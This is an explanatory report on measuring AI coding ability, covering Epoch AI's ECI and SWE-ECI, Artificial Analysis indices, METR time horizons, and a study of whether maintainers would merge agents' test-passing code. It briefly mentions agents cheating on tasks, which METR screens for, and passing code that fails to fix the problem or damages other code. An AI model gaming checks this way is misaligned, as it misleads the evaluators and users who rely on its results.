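The slope matters because two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still separate models very differently. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4.

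| Predicted result | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its own level, but it saturates sooner. *A benchmark is a sensor* links this to how much the questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard is sensitive over a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widens that range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

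Epoch AI infers the difficulties from the scores of models tested on more than one benchmark, rather than setting them by hand. Its data for three maths benchmarks show how this works. Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K but 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common here, but GPT-4o mini's scores link GSM8K to OTIS Mock AIME, and GPT-5's link OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath. The ECI uses all such links at once.

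Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI adjusts some scores to account for guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice test, for example, guessing earns 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to make 25% count as 0%, and a score of 70% becomes 60%. Epoch AI also raises scores on benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions, so that answering every sound question counts as 100%. This second adjustment works only if models fail the faulty questions. Using OpenAI's count of 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it would raise Claude Opus 5's score from 97.0% to 116%.

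If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. A model's ECI therefore describes what it can do at its best settings, which may cost more than a customer wants to pay.

### The two anchor models

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every model and every benchmark, all the predictions would stay the same. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The scale has no maximum, and a model at 165 isn't 10% more capable than one at 150.

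The anchor models have no margin of error by definition, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with an interval from 158.7 to 164.4. With intervals that wide, a half-point lead is no reason to prefer either model. Other models can have much wider intervals. Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

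Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, every 10-point rise multiplies the ratio of successes to failures on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 2.2 if the slope is 0.08. This equality comes from the shape of the curve Epoch AI chose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the relationship between a benchmark score and the ability people care about could take almost any shape. Equal gains on the ECI therefore needn't bring equal gains in useful software.

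### How the SWE-ECI rates software ability

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to derive an index for a single field from the general one. For software, Epoch keeps the general index's difficulties and slopes but discards each model's general ability score. It then fits a new ability score to the model's results on software benchmarks alone, minimising the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty for extreme values (regularisation). Finally, it rescales the scores so that the two anchor models are again at 130 and 150.

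This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the penalty and the rescaling. A model has a general ECI of 160 and a score on each of two software benchmarks.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (D) | 150 | 165 |
| Slope (a) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Predicted score at ability 160 | 73% | 40% |
| Actual score | 80% | 48% |
| Ability that predicts the actual score | 163.9 | 164.0 |

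To get the last row, solve the formula for C. If s is the actual score:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

The first benchmark gives 150 + ln(0.80/0.20)/0.10 = 163.9, and the second gives 165 + ln(0.48/0.52)/0.08 = 164.0. The model's SWE-ECI is therefore about 164, four points above its general ECI. It does as well on software as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 164, but worse than such a model on other work.

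Real scores rarely agree this closely. If the model had scored 40% on the second benchmark, that score would imply an ability of 159.9, while its score on the first would still imply 163.9. The best compromise is 161.7, which is slightly closer to 159.9 because scores on the second benchmark change faster with ability around that level.

A saturated benchmark has much less influence on the ability estimate. With a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15, a benchmark has a predicted score of 95.3% at ability 160 and 97.3% at ability 164. A four-point error in the ability estimate therefore changes the predicted score by only two percentage points, which hardly affects the fit.

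### Claude models in software and maths

In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026), Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude models generally had a SWE-ECI above their general ECI and a Math-ECI below it. The software advantage appeared in most generations, including recent ones. The maths gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within one point of their general ECI.

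This is more direct evidence about coding than the "Claudiness" component, which mostly reflected long tasks with tools. The coding scores of one developer's models consistently fall on the same side of their general scores, so models don't all have the same balance of abilities. But many software benchmarks also require long work with tools, so the advantage may not come entirely from writing better code.

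SWE-ECI and Math-ECI compare a model with other AI systems. If a Claude model has a higher SWE-ECI than Math-ECI, it beats other models by more in software than in maths, or trails them by less. This doesn't necessarily mean that programming is easier for the model than maths, in the way it might be for a person. The software ranking can also differ from the general one, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

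### The limits of a domain score

Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks to calculate a SWE-ECI, and the published margin of error doesn't fully reflect how little evidence that is. To calculate this margin, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random sample from the model's software scores, allowing the same score to appear more than once, and re-estimates the model's ability each time. It also varies the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes within their margins of error.

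With two benchmarks, half of these samples contain the same score twice. If the scores imply abilities of 163.9 and 159.9, the repeated fits range between those values. But if both imply about 164, every sample gives almost the same answer, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the difficulties and slopes. Two tests that agree by chance can therefore make the result look more certain than it is, even though a third software benchmark could give a very different answer.

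The general index includes the software benchmarks, so the gap between the two scores understates how much a model's software ability differs from its other abilities. Suppose a model has a general ECI of 160 and a software score of 164, and software benchmarks supply half the information behind the general score. Its level on everything else must then be about 156, which is eight points below its software score and twice the published gap. To compare software with everything else, an evaluator should recalculate the general score without the software benchmarks.

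The SWE-ECI also can't show whether coding is improving faster than maths. If all developers made unusually rapid progress in coding for a year, their new models would pass more of the hardest coding tests, which would lower those tests' estimated difficulty in the general index. The models' SWE-ECIs would therefore stay close to their general ECIs. The anchors have a similar effect, because they set GPT-5's score 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in every domain, whatever the size of its actual lead.

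Readers can still see a sudden jump by one model, or a model family whose coding score moves from below its general score to above it. To study the pace of progress in one field, Epoch AI instead built a separate index from maths benchmarks. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight-line trend since 2023. Evaluators could build a similar index from software benchmarks to check whether coding progress had accelerated, but a point on the coding index still wouldn't equal a point on the maths index.

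### Artificial Analysis' weighted averages

The company Artificial Analysis mostly uses a simpler method, taking a weighted average of scores on a few tests. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* covers software work, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* covers its general index.

| | Coding Agent Index 2.1 | Intelligence Index 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Coding agents with particular models and settings | Models under standard conditions |
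| Tests | FrontierCode-AA 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability |
| Weights | One third for each test | 25% for each of the four categories |
| Coding share | 100% | 25%: FrontierCode 2.0 has 15% and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 10% |

Anyone can work out why one of these scores changed. For example, a 10-point gain on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the Intelligence Index if nothing else changes. But models with very different coding scores can have the same total. A model that scores 80 on both coding tests and 60 on everything else gets 65, and so does a model that scores 65 on everything.

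The Coding Agent Index weights its tests equally, which makes each task in a smaller test count for more. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks and the code-question test has 124, so each Terminal-Bench task counts for almost twice as much as each code-question task. A test on which the agents' scores vary widely also affects the ranking more than one on which they score about the same.

The 25% coding share of the Intelligence Index understates the role of programming. Another 15% comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, which Artificial Analysis counts as science, though agents do the research in a terminal. A model that improves at command-line work may therefore gain in both categories.

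Subtracting a model's ECI from its SWE-ECI shows whether it is unusually good at coding, but subtracting its Intelligence Index score from its Coding Agent Index score does not. A score of 60 on the Coding Agent Index and 55 on the Intelligence Index could mean that the coding tests are easier. The two indices also use different scaffolds and different versions of Terminal-Bench. It is safer to compare how the same group of models ranks on each index. If a model ranks third on the Coding Agent Index with its best agent and tenth on the Intelligence Index, coding is probably one of its strengths, though the scaffold may account for part of the difference.

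The contents of the Coding Agent Index also change often. Artificial Analysis released eight versions between May and November 2026. It replaced SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE in June, and DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October. The other two original tests remain, but Terminal-Bench has moved from version 2.0 to 4.1, and the grading of the code-question test has changed several times. A score from June therefore can't be compared with one from November.

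The general index has changed in the same way. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 kept seven earlier tests. Only two of those, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, remain in version 5.0.1, both in revised forms. Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over several years. It uses the same family of statistical methods as the ECI.

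Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each ability by how often it appears in a profession's tasks. The *Engineering Index* covers civil, electrical and mechanical engineering, and coding makes up only 15% of it. Someone looking for a software measure could easily choose it by mistake.

### Choosing a coding measure, a general index or both

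The choice depends on the decision the score will inform. An evaluator can make it in four steps:

1. List the work that the decision affects. If nearly all of it is software, start with a coding measure. If software is a small part, start with a general index. Use both if a difference between coding and other abilities could change the decision.
2. Check which tests, settings and version lie behind each score. If a coding score rests on two benchmarks, read both results separately.
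3. Decide how large a gap would change the decision, and compare it with the margin of error.
4. If the decision concerns a particular job, test the leading candidates on examples of that job.

The Coding Agent Index is a reasonable starting point for the booking company, which wants a tool to change its Python code, because the index rates complete agents. Artificial Analysis also publishes each agent's cost and running time, and warns that a higher score doesn't make an agent best for every kind of work. If the engineers mainly need help understanding old code, the code-question test is more relevant than the average. They can then run the best few agents on their own 30 tasks.

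A general index is useful if the company also wants the same model to answer customers' emails and summarise contracts. Suppose model P has a SWE-ECI of 163 and a general ECI of 158, while model Q has 160 and 162. P looks slightly better for software and Q for the wider job. But margins of about three points are common for leading models even on the general index, so the company should test both. If they do about equally well, it can choose the cheaper one.

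Tracking progress requires scores that stay comparable over time, and the ECI suits this purpose for general progress. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the four-point gap in the worked example equals about three and a half months of progress. All the values should come from the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds data and changes its methods. The same July 2025 model, Kimi K2, scored 134.9 in the earlier data with the three maths tests and 140.6 in September 2026.

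To measure coding progress, an evaluator can run old and new models on the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget. Published scores may not meet these conditions. Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026, so a newer model's higher score could partly reflect the better scaffold. The tasks also need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Evaluators can also use time horizons, which express ability as the length of task an agent can complete.

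Safety teams deciding on safeguards should read the same numbers more cautiously than buyers do, because they need to know what a model could do at its best rather than how it performs at an affordable setting. The ECI suits this purpose because it uses each model's highest score, but safety teams should also look at the upper end of the margin of error.

A general software score isn't specific enough for assessing the risk of cyberattacks. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, because the general index contains almost none. A general index is more useful for detecting a sudden rise in ability across many fields. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method. Anthropic divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate, and a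 ratio above 1 suggests that progress has accelerated. For example, if the rate rose from 10 to 15 points a year, the ratio would be 1.5.

A safety team could require a closer review if either the domain score or the general score passes a preset limit. A high general score shouldn't be necessary, since a specialised model can be dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest. The team should also check how often the model refuses tasks. Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that a safety refusal blocks, so a model that refuses 10% of the tasks could lose up to 10 points on the Coding Agent Index. A buyer may reasonably treat those refusals as failures, but a safety team should retest the model with the refusals removed, because someone who bypassed the safeguards would have access to the abilities behind them.

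## Expressing coding ability as hours of human work

The ECI compares models only with one another, but METR measures ability in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and usually reports the 50% and 80% horizons. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is that a horizon requires a human time for every task, whereas the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to anything outside them.

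### How METR measures a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, so a single slow worker has less influence than in an ordinary average. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

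Next, METR chooses a scaffold by trying the agent on a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent on every task in the main set, typically six or eight times, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a failure. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to look for runs in which the agent may have cheated. Several reviewers check those runs and correct the scores.

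METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, or how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. The curve has the same form as the ECI's but uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two as large as that from eight to sixteen.

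METR groups closely similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. Like Epoch AI with the SWE-ECI, METR finds the margin of error by repeated random sampling, in its case of families, tasks and runs.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer than 8 hours, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which the agent reaches on tasks ln(4)/0.6, or about 2.31, doublings shorter than 8 hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 1.6 hours.

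| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon here is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the gap METR found in its original paper. The gap depends on the slope. A second agent with the same 8-hour 50% horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 3.6 hours and would pass only 8% of 32-hour tasks. It would suit someone who needs dependable help with half-day tasks better, although a chart of 50% horizons would show the two agents as equal.

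On the first agent's curve, the 99% horizon would be less than two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean

The hours in a horizon describe how hard a task is by how long it takes a human, though people often read them as how long an AI system can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because agents often write code in one go and look up less, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might never run for eight hours.

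A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still pass some of them every time and fail others every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time, but extra attempts can't help GPT-5 with the third of tasks that it always fails.

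Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When an agent tried one task several times, it either passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and followed the fitted curve, that figure would be about 60%.

An evaluator also cannot make a long task by adding up short ones. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems still counts as a one-hour task, because many people or many copies of an agent could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

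A horizon measured on software also doesn't apply to all work of the same length. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical problems, treats a horizon as a benchmark-specific summary that depends on the choice of human baseline and type of task. The method hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlated only weakly with AI success on video-understanding tasks.

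Lastly, METR's human testers start each task with little or no background, as a new hire or a freelance contractor would. An employee who already knows the code would usually be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do an employee's day of work. Suppose a contractor needs two hours to change the booking company's refund rule, mostly to work out how the code fits together. The engineer who wrote the code needs 15 minutes. On METR's scale this is a two-hour task, but an agent that completes it saves the engineer 15 minutes at most.

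METR makes this point itself, and adds that most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Its tasks are less messy than those jobs, and even within its original suite, agents did worse on the messier tasks.

### The 228 tasks and their ceiling

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The larger suite has 66 very short tasks, 157 from METR's HCAST collection and five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. METR also removed or revised older tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat.

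The new suite changed the estimates for models that had not changed themselves.

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the "1106" version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
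| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR had first reported that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one, which means growth of about 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year, respectively. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

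A suite can locate a horizon only if it has enough tasks that the agent fails. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so solving one or two more could raise a horizon significantly. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning work, which AI companies were already training their models to do. The larger suite partly fixes the first problem. With it, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The second problem remains, because a suite built from the kinds of work that AI companies train their models on most will show faster progress than other suites.

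Newer models soon reached the limit of what the larger suite could measure too. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Estimates of 20 hours for one model and 30 for another on these tasks are therefore very weak evidence about which is better.

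### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work that matters for speeding up AI research. Some of the new tasks are estimated to take humans far longer than those in the earlier suite, and others are more open-ended.

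Growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

The earlier estimates give a rough check on this. Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. A 40-hour week is 2.9 doublings longer, and GPT-6 Astra appeared about ten months later, so the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. The two horizons come from different test suites, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

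The new doubling time isn't clear evidence that progress has sped up. Some news reports, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), compare it with four months on the "original" chart. But the first chart showed seven months, and four months is closer to the figure for models since 2023 on the January suite. For models since 2024, METR had already calculated a doubling time of 89 days (about 2.9 months). A doubling time depends on the starting year as well as the tasks, so a report should state both.

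The longer horizons are also based on weaker human data. Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. When METR compared earlier estimates with real times, it found that 80% were within a factor of four of its best estimate of the true length. A task rated at 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but if experts tend to overestimate how long big projects take, all the longest horizons will be too high.

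The update also tested judgement, which the original suite hardly did. In one task, models designed AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff didn't consider any of them useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had scored "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

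Newsroom America, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, links the gap to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in code and maths because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

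METR has too few judgement tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. Results on these tasks also can't be expressed in hours, because a time horizon can only be calculated from tasks with a clear pass or fail and a sensible human completion time. The work-week figure therefore applies to well-specified technical tasks. A separate test is needed to measure whether an agent can choose what to build.

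### How much the statistics change the answer

Fitting a logistic curve can produce odd results because the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which agents occasionally fail. Those failures flatten the curve, which can lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon. In a March 2026 research note, METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

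METR tried other curves and found that reasonable choices could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. It also corrected a mistake in its own calculation, where a penalty had made the curves too flat. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from the RE-Bench tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every run after Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation work elsewhere, so contamination seems a less likely explanation.

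METR generally responds to criticism of its modelling by saying that reasonable alternatives usually give results within its published intervals, which are very wide. It considers task selection the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it doesn't help readers who take only the central estimate from a chart.

Nguyen and Fithian question the more basic assumption that equal steps in human time are equally hard for AI systems. They reanalysed the results for the 228 tasks and 26 AI models, estimating how difficulty rises with human time instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. The relationship was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a typical half-hour task was hardly more difficult for an AI model than a two-minute one.

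A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The new curves predicted held-out results better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original intervals. The finding affects estimates for GPT-4-era models much more than those for the newest models.

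METR had already tested flexible curves in its note, fitting a separate one to each model, but they predicted no better than a simple logistic curve with one slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single flexible shape to all models at once, which probably explains why theirs predicted better.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results partly supports METR's chart. Their method also gives each model an ability score that isn't converted into time. After rescaling, these scores almost match METR's horizons, and they do so more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore rank models by ability quite well even where its time estimates are wrong.

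Nguyen and Fithian warn that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than those they studied. If 40-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for agents than 15-hour ones, a small improvement in a model could make its horizon rise sharply. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall even as models keep improving. The November suite includes tasks in this longer range, so they need the same check.

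### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the horizons

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at errors in the human times. METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known, even if it comes from one person or an expert's guess. Including this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

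The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that doubles all the human times also doubles every model's horizon. A rise from 1 hour to 8 becomes a rise from 2 hours to 16, which is still three doublings in the same period.

An error that grows with task length would have a larger effect. Suppose the longest horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 32 hours over 20 months, which is five doublings, or one every four months. If the experts had overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two and the short ones not at all, the true rise would be from 1 hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings, or one every five months. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check it. This would make the hard tasks look shorter than they are, and growth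 look slower than it is.

Some of the corrections proposed so far raise horizons, and others lower them. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. METR argues in its note that random errors inflate the leading models' horizons, because the longest recorded task times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. Its rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

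This makes the trend more useful than any single point on it. Evaluators can say with some confidence that time horizons on tasks like METR's have doubled every few months, but they are much less certain whether a particular model's horizon is 10 hours or 20.

### Horizons on a company's own work

Even if the trend on METR's tasks is robust, the trend on real work could differ. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned them than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to compare METR's tasks with real work. Faisal reports that Naam's 80% horizons for work inside the companies were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times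 as long as the Google figure.

This gap is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam mainly criticises forecasts that extend METR's trend, and the estimates in this comparison come from converting models' ECI scores into horizons. Errors in that conversion add to the ratio. The ratio would also grow if the companies measure a task by how long their own staff would need, while METR uses people new to the code, because the same work would then get a shorter length inside the company. In the refund example, this difference alone accounts for a factor of eight. Naam also credits METR with recognising that real work is messier and with improving its tests.

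The booking company can avoid the conversion by measuring a horizon on its own work. Its existing 30 tasks all take one to two hours, which is too narrow a range to fit a curve. Suppose its engineers collect some tasks that take them about 30 minutes and others that take about four hours, and an agent passes 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones.

The logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures is 1.39 for the short tasks and −0.41 for the long ones. It falls by 1.79 over three doublings, or about 0.6 per doubling. The curve therefore reaches 50% at 0.41/0.6, or roughly 0.7, doublings below four hours, which gives a horizon of about two and a half hours.

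Those hours are the time of people who know the booking system, so they are a better guide to the company's own work than METR's figure would be. The estimate would still be rough with only a few dozen tasks. The company should include tasks of several lengths between the two to check that success falls steadily as tasks get longer. It should also keep the tasks that the agent always fails, since they show which work the engineers will have to keep doing.

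## Checking whether passing code would be accepted

Evaluators usually count a task as done when the automatic checks pass, whether they are measuring a time horizon or a pass rate. But maintainers of open-source projects often reject code that works.

Hidden tests run the code and check the results, so they miss any fault that doesn't affect those results. Suppose an agent writes the booking company's new refund rule and passes every test. An engineer could still reject the change for reasons like these:

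- **Readability.** The rule is a single 60-line function with variables named `x1` and `tmp`, and the next person to edit it will struggle to follow it.
- **Conventions.** The booking system already has a function that works out the hours left before a booking, but the agent wrote its own. If the company later fixes how the original handles clock changes, refunds will still use the uncorrected version.
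- **Damage to other code.** To round refunds down, the agent edited a rounding function that invoices also use, and some invoices are now a cent short. Regression tests catch this only if one of them checks such an invoice.

### METR's study with project maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

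The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, much as they would a normal pull request. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the code was to being ready to merge. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly. It told them that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones.

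METR made two allowances for the agents. It deleted stray debugging files from their work, and it asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, which their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close to acceptable. Whether a fix is accepted therefore depends a good deal on the reviewer's taste.

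METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's solutions to 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The adjustment assumes that a strict reviewer rejects good AI code as often as good human code.

### The gap between passing and acceptance

After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, while maintainers accepted its code on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass.

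The human baseline is the least certain part of this calculation, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty. The baseline of 68% comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of about 13 points either way. If the true rate were 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted 39% of human fixes, so we can be confident of its direction but not its size.

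The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so some of that difference may come from that person's standards.

Many rejections were for reasons other than style. METR sorted rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure of the core function, meaning the change didn't properly fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes also failed to fix the problem properly. Claude Opus 4 got few additional changes accepted, though more of its failures were only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

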